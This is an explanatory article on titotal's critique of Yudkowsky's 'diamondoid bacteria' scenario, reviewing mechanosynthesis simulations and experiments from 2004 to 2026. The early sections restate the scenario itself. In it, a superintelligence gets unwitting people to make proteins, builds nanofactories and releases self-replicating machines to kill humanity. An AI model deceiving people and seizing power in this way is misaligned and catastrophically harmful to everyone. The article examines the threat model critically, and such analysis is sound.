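# titotal's "Diamondoid bacteria" critique of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

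## The scenario titotal set out to test

"Diamondoid bacteria" are hypothetical microscopic machines that could copy themselves and would be made of a very stiff, densely bonded material. They come from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses them to illustrate how a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) could kill everyone on Earth. On 29 September 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published an investigation of the idea, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. It appeared on Substack and on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where AI risk is often discussed.

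titotal works on nanoscale simulations but claims no special expertise in this branch of nanotechnology, and so consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had tried some of the relevant experiments. titotal wanted to know what diamondoid bacteria are supposed to be, how far research towards them has got, and what obstacles people or an AI would meet in building them. The answer was discouraging for any would-be builder: the research had stalled, and titotal doubted that AI would revive it fast enough to make it a good weapon. In the comments titotal kept the claim narrow. The post deals with one proposed method of killing everyone and does not try to debunk AI risk as a whole.

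### Yudkowsky's scenario

The passage that titotal quotes comes from item 2 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a June 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He begins the item by arguing that a sufficiently capable AI with even a moderately good channel for influencing the outside world would not find it difficult to reach overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". This independence matters because an AI that runs on human-built computers and human-run power stations has a reason to leave people alive to maintain them, and it would lose that reason once it could make its own machinery.

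Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as his example. The AI designs new proteins, the chain molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, and gets people to make and combine them without knowing whom they are working for. The proteins form a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds the real machinery. That machinery builds diamondoid bacteria, which run on sunlight and take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON, in Yudkowsky's abbreviation) from the air. They multiply, spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bodies and act everywhere at once, so that nobody has time to resist. Yudkowsky also takes a dig at earlier critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how a protein folds. He writes that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures.

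Yudkowsky calls this scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence would kill everyone if it didn't care to avoid doing so. In mathematics, a lower bound is a figure that a quantity cannot fall below. Yudkowsky (2006) had earlier used a bridge to explain this reasoning: an engineer may not know the exact weight a bridge will bear, but can still calculate that it will carry vehicles of at least 30 tons. Similarly, nobody can say which plan a superintelligence would choose, but if a human can think of one that would work, the superintelligence has at least that one available, and probably better ones. Because the scenario is not a forecast, pointing out that an AI would more likely do something else is not an objection to it.

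Thirty tons is a lower bound on what the bridge can hold only if the bridge does hold thirty tons, and a plan sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could do only if the plan would work. Yudkowsky was confident on this point, writing that detailed analysis had established "what definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" for nanotechnology. titotal's investigation tests whether that confidence was justified. If the example fails, the general claim may still be true, since there could be other routes to the same power, but it loses the support Yudkowsky gave it.

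### Drexler's proposal

The analysis Yudkowsky had in mind goes back to the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", tiny mobile devices that would bond atoms together into any stable pattern their operator wanted. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that once briefly studied the field, quotes his statement that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Drexler has since told the foundation that building things literally atom by atom is an inaccurate popularisation of his idea, and that his later proposal does not include a universal assembler.

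He worked out that later proposal in *Nanosystems* (1992), a far more technical book. The proposal's central process is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive atoms or molecules into position. In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes ingredients in a liquid or a gas, sets the temperature and pressure, and relies on random collisions to bring the right molecules together. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the difference with LEGO. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and hoping some click together. A living cell does better because its ribosomes (the molecular machines that string proteins together) join small ready-made pieces in a set order. Mechanosynthesis would be like picking up single bricks and putting each one where it should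 go.

The bonds Drexler most wanted to make in this way are covalent bonds, strong bonds in which two atoms share electrons. Diamond is hard because covalent bonds join each of its carbon atoms to four others in a rigid, regular network. Diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the line of research titotal went on to examine, is the attempt to build diamond or diamond-like structures by mechanical placement.

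A nanofactory is a system of many such placing machines that can make a range of products, including another nanofactory. According to the figures from *Nanosystems* that Open Philanthropy lists, machines would position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours, and a production system could double its equipment in the same time. This doubling makes the idea frightening as well as attractive, because thirty doublings multiply a quantity about a billionfold and, at 10,000 seconds each, would take about three and a half days.

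Drexler meant these numbers to be conservative. For instance, he analysed computers that work by sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to calculate than electronic ones at that scale. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, four years later he and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology, calculated that a less conservative design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. So there is some basis for treating the figures in *Nanosystems* as lower bounds on performance. But they are conservative about how well the machines would perform once they existed, not about whether anybody could build the first one. Open Philanthropy found little consensus among scientists on feasibility in general.

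There are two broad ideas of how to start. The "hard" route uses scanning probe microscopes, which image a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. A scanning tunnelling microscope measures a small electric current between the tip and the surface, and an atomic force microscope measures the force on the tip. Both can also move atoms. IBM researchers showed this in 1990 by spelling out the company's initials in xenon atoms. This was not yet mechanosynthesis, because sliding xenon across a surface makes no covalent bonds. The "soft" route starts with biological molecules such as proteins and DNA, which fold and assemble themselves. The aim is to use these to build harder machines later.

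Drexler prefers the soft route, and Yudkowsky's scenario follows it, starting with proteins and moving to diamondoid afterwards. The experiments titotal reviews belong to the hard route, so their failure is less direct evidence against the scenario, although both routes must eventually arrive at the same chemistry. The step from soft to hard is also uncertain. Richard Jones, a physicist who favours soft methods, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted whether soft nanosystems could lead to hard ones.

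Diamond is less essential to Drexler's programme than its reputation suggests. In December 2008 he wrote that diamond synthesis "seems almost irrelevant to progress toward advanced nanosystems", because it was both difficult and unnecessary at that stage of research. The blog post *Eric Drexler Renounces Diamond, Takes Vow of Poverty, Praises Fool's Gold* (2008) quotes this remark and his promise to explain why fool's gold, an iron mineral, is the better material. Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky made diamond famous in connection with nanotechnology.

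### How the scenario reached its present form

The scenario is much older than the phrase. The 2006 draft with the bridge in it became a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In that chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes an AI that solves protein folding, obtains custom proteins through unwitting helpers and uses them as a first, primitive stage of nanotechnology. He imagined this taking about a week. The AI's goal in this version is "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world at large scale and at its own speed. Molecular nanotechnology fits because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are precise parts in ready supply. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the scenario was his own speculation: "Of course this whole scenario is strictly something I am thinking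 of." He also made the lower-bound argument, though not by that name, when he wrote that an AI with thousands of years of subjective thinking time might come up with something better and would take another path if one were blocked.

Yudkowsky was using the word "diamondoid" by 2013. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, a set of questions and answers about jobs and automation, Yudkowsky (2013) explains why a superintelligence would not bother to earn money. The superintelligence would go from custom proteins to an artificial counterpart of the ribosome, then through second-stage and third-stage nanotechnology, and finally to "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology". He leaves open what might come after that, since anything more advanced "is just overkill" from a human point of view.

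The airborne, solar-powered part comes from a different source, a paper by Robert Freitas on how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world. Freitas was a nanotechnology researcher who later became a central figure in the diamond work. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, he calculated that machines about a thousandth of a millimetre across, powered by sunlight and using the elements in air, could black out the sky in less than three days. He thought that replicators made almost wholly of those four elements would be very difficult to build, but "at least theoretically possible". His claim is much more tentative than the item in "AGI Ruin".

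Yudkowsky seems to have coined the name "diamondoid bacteria" himself. titotal searched for the exact phrase and found nothing in Google Scholar and only a handful of results in ordinary Google, all of them by Yudkowsky or traceable to him, the earliest a tweet of 15 September 2021. titotal guesses that he meant it as poetic licence, to make nanobots feel more real. The ideas he combined under the name came largely from Drexler and Freitas, who had at least tried to do the calculations. Some readers wrongly concluded that he had invented the whole thing, and one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote of having loathed the term since realising that "he just made it up".

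The label had mixed results in making the danger feel real. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, listed diamondoid bacteria among the images that made the subject feel unreal to him, though he allowed that such things might still happen. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the effective altruism movement, called the idea "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. *For FAI*, an earlier LessWrong post from Yudkowsky's own circle, objects that molecular nanotechnology is less probable than superhuman AI, so including it makes the story harder to believe. The post also uses a LEGO analogy, comparing building molecular nanotechnology to making any structure one likes by shaking a bin of bricks blindfolded. The analogy fits the protein stage, in which the AI has to rely on molecules finding their own places, but mechanosynthesis is meant to work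 in the opposite way.

### What "diamondoid" means

The phrase is a problem partly because "diamondoid" already had a meaning in chemistry, where it refers to a family of hydrocarbons whose atoms form rigid cages. The simplest, adamantane, has one cage, and larger ones have several joined together. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use the word much more loosely, for almost any very stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of bonds. titotal quotes a definition from one of their websites that includes carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire. Sapphire is aluminium oxide, which has neither diamond's composition nor its structure, and titotal had never heard a materials scientist call it diamondoid. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that such a broad definition seems to include glass, in which case diamondoid microbes already exist, because diatoms, a kind of algae,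 have glassy cell walls.

titotal thought the usage a mistake with practical costs. A reader who meets "diamondoid bacteria" will assume that it is an expert's term, look it up, find nothing and conclude that the writer is bluffing. Andrew Clough, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this too strict. English speakers can add "-oid" to a noun to mean something like the thing without being it, so that a bean bag might count as a "chairoid", and they are free to do so even where some specialist field has given the resulting word a narrower sense. Physicists distinguish speed from velocity and most people do not. Perhaps 100,000 people, he guessed, know "diamondoid" as the name of the adamantane family. titotal answered that a new word for a broad class of materials would have been fine, but this one had had an accepted scientific definition since the 1960s, and using it for something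 else was "just sloppy and confusing".

Clough is right about ordinary English, but Yudkowsky was pointing to a technical literature as his evidence, and readers who want to check that evidence need terms that lead them to it. As titotal acknowledged, the dispute matters little to the physics, because the researchers who tried to build these structures worked with carbon, where the two meanings largely overlap.

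On 8 November 2023, Yudkowsky commented under the post that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices mechanically. titotal considered the new term worse. Covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry and every living bacterium is full of them, so the term does not distinguish the machines from ordinary bacteria. titotal supposed Yudkowsky meant that the machines would have covalent bonds where bacteria rely on much weaker forces, and asked to see the research behind this idea.

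## titotal's evidence and argument

The research titotal could find was about diamond, and most of it came from one group. Robert Freitas, who had done the calculation about airborne replicators, and Ralph Merkle began working towards a nanofactory in 2000, while at the nanotechnology company Zyvex. Their project became the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network whose members found their own funding. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries, according to its own *What is a Nanofactory?*. They hoped to build a machine, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would make diamondoid products from simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas.

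In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal describes a four-step plan in which the researchers would first get diamond mechanosynthesis to work at all, then use it to build complex structures under programmed control, then run huge numbers of these operations in parallel, and finally build the nanofactory. The fourth item on the group's own list is instead the design and simulation of nanoscale machines, and all four abilities together would make the nanofactory possible.

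titotal read the timetable as having the first three steps complete by 2023 and commercial nanofactories working by 2030. The projection on the Nanofactory Collaboration's website assumed funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. The group valued the time and equipment it actually had at about $200,000 a year up to 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. titotal did not blame the researchers for missing the dates, since very ambitious projects rarely finish on time and this one was short of money.

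titotal counted about a dozen peer-reviewed articles that they had produced, mostly in minor journals, along with some book chapters and patent applications. As far as titotal could tell, all of this work was theoretical or computational. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* lists "No entries" under its heading for experimental work on diamond mechanosynthesis tools.

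The group's theoretical work was substantial, though. In a three-year project that ended in 2007, the group modeled 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that together were supposed to build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, and checked for unwanted side reactions. titotal skimmed the group's papers, saw no obvious problems with their methods, and picked one paper to explain in detail.

### Placing two carbon atoms

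The paper, published in 2004 by David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle, is about a single operation in which a tool carries a carbon dimer (a pair of bonded carbon atoms) to a diamond surface, sets it down and withdraws. This is harder than laying a brick, because a bricklayer holds the brick by friction and can let go. Friction does not really exist for single atoms, so the tool has to bond chemically with the dimer, and that bond has to break at the right moment. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away.

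The tip of the proposed tool is a molecule of three joined adamantane cages in which germanium or silicon atoms replace two of the corner carbons. The dimer is attached to these two atoms. Carbon typically bonds less strongly to germanium or silicon than to other carbon, so the designers expected the bonds between the tool and the dimer to break first, leaving the dimer on the diamond.

Mann and colleagues checked this with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of atoms and molecules from quantum mechanics. They computed the system's energy with the tool holding the dimer above the surface, with the dimer bonded to both tool and surface, and with the tool withdrawn and the dimer left behind. titotal reports that bonding lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts (eV) and that withdrawing the tool takes about 5 eV. For comparison, breaking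 an ordinary carbon-carbon single bond takes between 3 and 4 eV.

The cost of withdrawal is not a serious obstacle in itself, because a microscope can supply the energy by pulling. But the dimer may come away with the tool, and that outcome costs less. titotal gives the difference as 1 eV, which does not follow from the rounded figures of 3 and 5. The more exact energies appear in a patent on the same kind of tool, Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*:

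| | Germanium tool | Silicon tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when the dimer bonds to the surface | 3.69 eV | 3.53 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw the tool and take the dimer back | 3.69 eV | 3.53 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw the tool and leave the dimer | 4.35 eV | 5.38 eV |
| Extra cost of leaving the dimer | 0.66 eV | 1.85 eV |
| Simulated withdrawals that left the dimer | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

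The germanium tool's penalty for leaving the dimer is therefore 0.66 eV, and the "1 eV" in the original text seems to be a generous rounding. The same passage gives the silicon tool's penalty as about 3 eV, which is hard to reconcile with 1.85 eV. With either set of figures, both tools are better at removing dimers than at placing them.

Moving atoms do not always follow the lowest-energy path, so the energies alone do not determine the outcome. Mann and colleagues therefore simulated the withdrawal five times with each tool. The dimer came away with the silicon tool in all five runs and with the germanium tool in four. The researchers considered one success in five acceptable for a first demonstration but not for manufacturing. With only five runs, the germanium tool's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

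They explained the one success by comparing the 1 eV penalty with about 17 eV of internal energy in the system. As a reviewer, titotal would have asked where the 17 eV came from. A simple estimate of the heat energy of the whole model, about 250 atoms at room temperature, gives roughly the same figure. Only a small part of that energy would be available to any one bond at a given moment, so the comparison makes success look easier than it is.

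The tools could also spoil one another. If two meet dimer to dimer, they can fuse into one useless molecule. Fusion releases energy, but by the patent's figures it has a barrier of nearly 2 eV, which would normally prevent it at room temperature. The method may overestimate that barrier, so fusion remains possible. One tool's dimer can more easily pull hydrogen atoms off another tool, because the barrier is only 0.48 eV. titotal assumed that stray hydrogen in the air would do the same damage, although the group generally planned to work in a vacuum. Keeping the tools apart avoids both reactions between them, but that is awkward in a factory that needs enormous numbers of tools.

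The group later got better results. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), Peng and colleagues reported that the germanium tool worked at temperatures up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin but was not controllable at 300. They also simulated placing a second dimer near the first and a third between them. titotal thought it "very weird and unlikely" that the system would end up in the higher-energy state every time, but admitted not knowing enough about how these simulations handle mechanical force.

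A commenter replied that the state with the higher energy might have the lower free energy. Free energy also accounts for how many ways the atoms can move and arrange themselves at a given temperature, and it determines which state is more likely once the system has had time to settle. The point is correct in principle, but the effect is probably too small here. To offset 0.66 eV at room temperature, the state with the dimer on the diamond would need about a hundred billion times as many arrangements as the other.

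A better explanation may be that the system does not have time to settle. The outcome depends on which bonds break first when the tool pulls away, and the patent notes that placement may be "kinetically favored" even though it requires energy overall. But the withdrawals simulated in 2004 lasted a trillionth of a second. A real microscope tip moves far more slowly, which would give the atoms many more chances to take the lower-energy path. titotal was right to be suspicious of the later result, but the reason given does not rule it out.

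The Nanofactory Collaboration also lists a 2005 tool design by Damian Allis and Drexler that releases energy, more than 1.6 eV on average, when it leaves the dimer behind. Allis and Drexler predicted about one failure in 10^24 operations at room temperature. The unfavourable energies in titotal's example therefore apply to one family of tools and are not a general obstacle to placing carbon. However, nobody had shown in a laboratory that the 2005 design worked.

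### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham was the only experimental team in the Collaboration. The Foresight Institute recounts that before he joined, Moriarty argued against the feasibility of molecular manufacturing in a 2004 debate with Chris Phoenix, who advocated it. Moriarty wrote that even the dimer placement Mann and colleagues had studied was "practically near-impossible". He asked, for instance, how anyone would locate one tool with another to strip off its hydrogen. He had also lost count of his own experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip instead of sliding across the surface.

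He still approved of the attempt and agreed to make it. In August 2008, the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that a British research council had awarded him £1.53 million over five years for the first laboratory experiments on diamond mechanosynthesis.

The group's website has little information about what happened next, so titotal emailed Moriarty. He replied that his team had spent ten months on diamond and obtained "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images with an atomic force microscope, then switched to silicon. Other researchers had already imaged diamond with scanning tunnelling microscopes, and one team had used an electric current from such a microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from it. But Moriarty wanted to make bonds by mechanical force, which required the force microscope. At the time of the post, titotal knew of only one group that had used one to see the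 individual atoms of a diamond surface. Without such images, experimenters cannot tell whether they have succeeded in placing a dimer.

Part of the difficulty was the tip, which has to end in a suitable arrangement of atoms to give a sharp image and often loses that arrangement in use. On silicon, the experimenter can usually restore it by applying a voltage pulse or pushing the tip into the surface, so that it picks up a fresh coating of silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back, which Moriarty called "a frustratingly slow process".

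The surface was also a problem. Researchers can make large, atomically flat areas of silicon by heating a sample to about 1,200 °C with an electric current and letting it cool. Good diamond surfaces take much more work. titotal considered this a typical practical problem that theorists miss, and one that nobody outside the specialty could have predicted. Until imaging improved, all the calculations about the best tool for placing carbon on diamond were useless for building a nanofactory.

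Experiments on silicon had made and broken covalent bonds by mechanical force, but attempts to do this with carbon on diamond had failed. Moriarty's team used a tip to operate a mechanical switch on a silicon surface, which titotal counted as a form of mechanosynthesis, although it did not add any atoms. Researchers at Osaka University had come closer to construction in 2003. According to Zyvex Labs, they pressed a tip against a silicon surface until a single atom came loose and stuck to the tip, then pressed the atom back into the hole. titotal appears to mention this experiment only briefly, as an example of sliding atoms around, which understates what it achieved.

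titotal also asked Moriarty whether Yudkowsky's scenario was plausible. "We are a long, long, loooong way" from it, he answered. It was 33 years since IBM's xenon atoms, and nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Researchers mostly pushed, pulled and slid atoms across a surface, and he thought it much more complicated to pick one up and drop it routinely.

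titotal found hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis in the literature after 2013 and called the field "fairly dead". One commenter knew of at least two private companies that were still pursuing it, which a search of journals could easily miss, and in 2025 and 2026 experimenters did place carbon mechanically, on silicon.

Other kinds of nanotechnology were doing well. Chemists had made molecular "cars" that ran at up to 300 nanometres an hour, and a British team had built a molecular arm that picked up another molecule and put it down elsewhere, driven by chemical changes, such as changes in acidity. titotal was most impressed by work with DNA. In DNA origami, researchers design strands that fold themselves into shapes such as cubes and flasks, and one team had used a DNA robot to target tumours in mice. titotal also pointed out that the self-replicating machines produced by evolution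 have the advantage of already existing.

### From one dimer to a nanofactory

The post mainly argues that the difficulty of placing one dimer points to more difficulty ahead. A builder who managed to place the first dimer would still have to place each one after it without getting the tool stuck. The Nanofactory Collaboration's own calculations support this worry. In those calculations, a second dimer that lands near the first can settle into 19 arrangements other than the best one, and five of these are stable enough to count as lasting defects. With three dimers there are 35 such arrangements, ten of them stable.

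Accuracy is therefore important. At room temperature, heat makes the dimer on the germanium tool wobble by about 0.046 nanometres, and an error of about 0.054 nanometres can be enough to produce a defect. The patent describes the accuracy as "only marginally adequate".

The tool also needs a new dimer after each placement. The proposed method is to add acetylene and then strip off its two hydrogen atoms. Acetylene reacts so slowly at room temperature that a one-litre container would need about two quadrillion germanium tools for one tool to pick up a molecule each second. At 600 kelvin, 420 tools would be enough. A workaround like this may well succeed, but it adds another process to get working.

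A self-sufficient machine would also need ways to collect carbon, get energy and move around. titotal acknowledged that Drexler and others had proposed designs for many of these, but expected each to run into endless practical problems, as the diamond work had.

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology had a poor record of predicting how long it would take to develop. titotal quotes Yudkowsky writing in 1999 that Drexler's rough date, as of 1995, had been 2015. Yudkowsky thought progress had sped up since then, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". The Collaboration also missed its timetable. Failed forecasts are a reason to distrust the same people's sense of how hard a technology is, though they are not evidence that it is impossible. titotal compared the field with fusion power, which people had been calling 20 years away for more than three decades even though the principle was understood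 and only the engineering seemed to remain. titotal thought molecular nanotechnology was about 20 years from reaching even that stage.

titotal's estimate was that, at the current rate of research, it would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all. This was a guess, with no calculation behind it, and the condition about the rate matters a great deal. In 2023 there was almost no published research on diamond mechanosynthesis, and the experimental record titotal had found consisted of one group's ten months. Fusion has stayed difficult through decades of well-funded work, whereas nobody had tried anything comparable here. The Nottingham experience is good evidence that the first step was harder than the theorists expected. It is much weaker evidence about what a large and sustained effort would achieve. titotal knew that the rate could change, and went on to argue that laboratory work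 would slow down even an advanced AI.

titotal wrote that it is very hard to show that a technology will never work if it does not break the laws of physics, but that this does not make the technology inevitable. titotal acknowledged that a new imaging technique might revive the research, and would have been happy to be proved wrong. titotal also called accusations of pseudoscience against the researchers unfair, because they had a plan with some theory behind it and made an honest attempt at a very hard problem, and most good ideas in science fail when tried. titotal guessed that if nanofactories like Drexler's are possible, they will be made of something other than diamondoid, because there are vastly more other materials to choose from and diamondoid had already proved so difficult to work with.

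## Is the technology possible, and would it beat biology?

titotal got a misleading picture of diamond mechanosynthesis from the journals. The papers did stop, but some of the researchers had gone into business. Damian Allis, who helped design the 2005 dimer tool, writes in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post on his blog, Somewhereville, that the last papers came out in 2011 and patent applications took their place. He had joined a company called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two prominent advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology, evidently Freitas and Merkle. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the security printer Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, which became Ottawa-based CBN Nano Technologies. The company's first experimental paper appeared in August 2025, and Freitas and Merkle are both authors of its main 2026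 papers.

So research was continuing in 2023 even though the literature was "fairly dead". This also weakens titotal's estimate of at least 60 years, which assumed the current rate of research, because research was moving faster than publications suggested. The company's May 2026 paper has 47 authors, nearly twice the number of people in the whole Nanofactory Collaboration in 2010, and the Canadian government helped fund the work.

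### How the Ottawa group places carbon

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp metal tip, and experimenters seldom know the exact arrangement of its last few atoms. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon chip that ends in a flat crystalline terrace tens of nanometres across. The surface below it holds scattered molecules, tall and narrow enough to act as sharp tips. When the chip passes over a molecule, the current through that molecule produces an image of the chip's underside, where the building takes place. The experimenters change tools by moving the chip to another molecule, and they clean the chip with the heating routine that Moriarty had said made silicon so much easier than diamond.

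The tool molecule resembles the one that Mann and colleagues simulated in 2004. It has one adamantane cage where theirs had three, with a germanium atom at the top and three legs that grip the silicon below. A carbon dimer stands on the germanium, attached by one bond where the 2004 design had two, and an iodine atom caps it. Placing the dimer takes five steps:

1. In a vacuum at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C), the experimenters find an upright tool and use it to image a patch of the probe. A layer of hydrogen atoms covers the silicon there and keeps it from reacting.
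2. They knock off two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, one on each side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
3. They move away from the site and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off the tool, exposing a reactive carbon atom.
4. They line the tool up with the bare pair, set the voltage to zero, bring the probe and the tool together, and draw them apart again. Each approach goes 50 picometres deeper than the one before, less than half the length of the dimer, and they take a new image after each until it changes.
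5. According to their simulations, the exposed carbon bonds to one silicon atom during the approach. On withdrawal, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the dimer tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

Only the transfer is mechanosynthesis, since the preparation uses voltage. But the hydrogen can also be removed mechanically. Barrera and colleagues pressed an uncapped tool against single chosen hydrogen atoms at zero voltage and removed them in 27 of 28 trials.

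The yields for carbon come from Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Add a dimer to one of the two, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
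| Do the same to the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

They also arranged nine dimers, 18 carbon atoms in all, in an X. Dimers placed this way stayed put for days to weeks. The four-carbon chains matter more than the X because making them required a new carbon-carbon bond, and building diamond would require making such bonds repeatedly.

### Sticking, hydrogen and compounding errors

titotal's main worry about the first dimer was that it would stay stuck to the tool. The calculated bond strengths suggested that it might. Breaking the bond between germanium and carbon takes 5.20 eV, and breaking the one between silicon and carbon takes 5.14 eV, so the dimer should have come off the silicon slightly more easily than off the tool. In practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The calculation used small stand-in molecules, and a difference of 0.06 eV is probably too fine for it to get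 right.

A bigger difference from the 2004 design is in the overall energies. Leaving the dimer behind required energy in that design, whereas in the Ottawa experiments the dimer ends up with two bonds to the silicon and the transfer releases energy overall. The results therefore do not contradict titotal's doubts about the older simulations, because the new tool and surface avoid the problem.

The worry about hydrogen was partly justified. In nine of the 351 attempts in the table, or about 3%, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of delivering its dimer. But the tools did not spoil one another, because they stand apart and each keeps its iodine cap until the experimenters need it. This works well with one active tool at a time, but a factory would need huge numbers of them close together, which the experiments did not test.

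titotal had guessed right about the material. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal suggested that if the original researchers had had time to study silicon as well as carbon, they might have found something useful to experimenters.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the layer of hydrogen. It left its dimer in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and often tore a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Even when the dimer transferred, it could settle in any of three arrangements, so the group could rarely aim for a particular structure that took more than about five steps. The hydrogen layer helps because it leaves the dimer only two places to bond.

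The group then set out to remove silicon atoms on purpose. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the dimer more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. (A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.) They used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size. In another test, one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and they removed it, a simple form of error correction.

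Without correction, even a low failure rate makes a long series of steps unlikely to succeed. If each step succeeds or fails independently, at the rates in the table, all four would succeed in a row about 70% of the time (0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70). A hundred placements at 97% each would all succeed only about 5% of the time. For an even chance of completing a thousand placements, the failure rate would have to be about 7 in 10,000.

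The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. The step performed beside a finished chain has the lowest yield, and Cowie and colleagues suspect that the neighbouring chain sometimes gets in the way. The microscope does show the result of each step before the next begins, though, so the experimenters can see a mistake and stop. Allis and Drexler had predicted almost no failures for their 2005 tool. The Ottawa tool is a different molecule working on a different surface, but its 24 failures in 351 attempts suggest that laboratory results can differ greatly from simulations.

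### What the experiments settle

Allis believes that the company has resolved a debate over feasibility that had lasted more than three decades. The best-known exchange, in 2003, was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley argued that a machine's "fat fingers" would leave no room to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that its "sticky fingers" would not let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, only reactive groups already bonded to a tool. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written by cryonics advocates who hope to use the technology to revive frozen patients, concludes that in these limited systems both problems turned out to be design problems, not fundamental barriers.

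That conclusion is fair. The experiments show that a tool can carry carbon to a chosen place, bond it there and let go, which a reasonable person could have doubted before. All the authors work or have worked for the company, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private, although it invites academics to request it. It would be good for another laboratory to repeat the work.

A nanofactory would need much more. The group has not grown any diamond, and its longest carbon structure is a chain of four atoms lying on silicon. One microscope works on one site at a time and stops repeatedly to take pictures, whereas Drexler imagined many devices working at once and far faster. Chemists make the tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool delivers a single dimer. Because the tools arrive already loaded, the group does not yet pick up carbon and put it down, the skill Moriarty thought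 so difficult. The work needs extreme cold and a very good vacuum, and no part of the apparatus can make another tool, let alone a copy of itself. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), a sympathetic report on the May paper, still called Drexler's vision "far from reality".

Biostasis answers the objection about cold and vacuum by arguing that a machine need not operate in the conditions in which it was built. Factories make computer chips in vacuum chambers and clean rooms, for example, but the chips work on an ordinary desk. This is a good argument for most nanotechnology, but it does not help Yudkowsky's scenario much. His bacteria would multiply in the open air, so they would have to build their copies there too, unless each one contained a vacuum chamber.

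### "Covalently bonded equivalents of biology"

Yudkowsky expects such machines to be far stronger than living things. His change of name from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria led to a second argument, in late 2023, about whether they would be. titotal collected statements Yudkowsky had made over some fifteen years that proteins are weak because van der Waals forces hold them together. These are weak attractions between neighbouring atoms, which Yudkowsky likened to static cling. In the discussion after a TED talk, he imagined an AI going beyond synthetic biology to "covalently bonded equivalents of biology".

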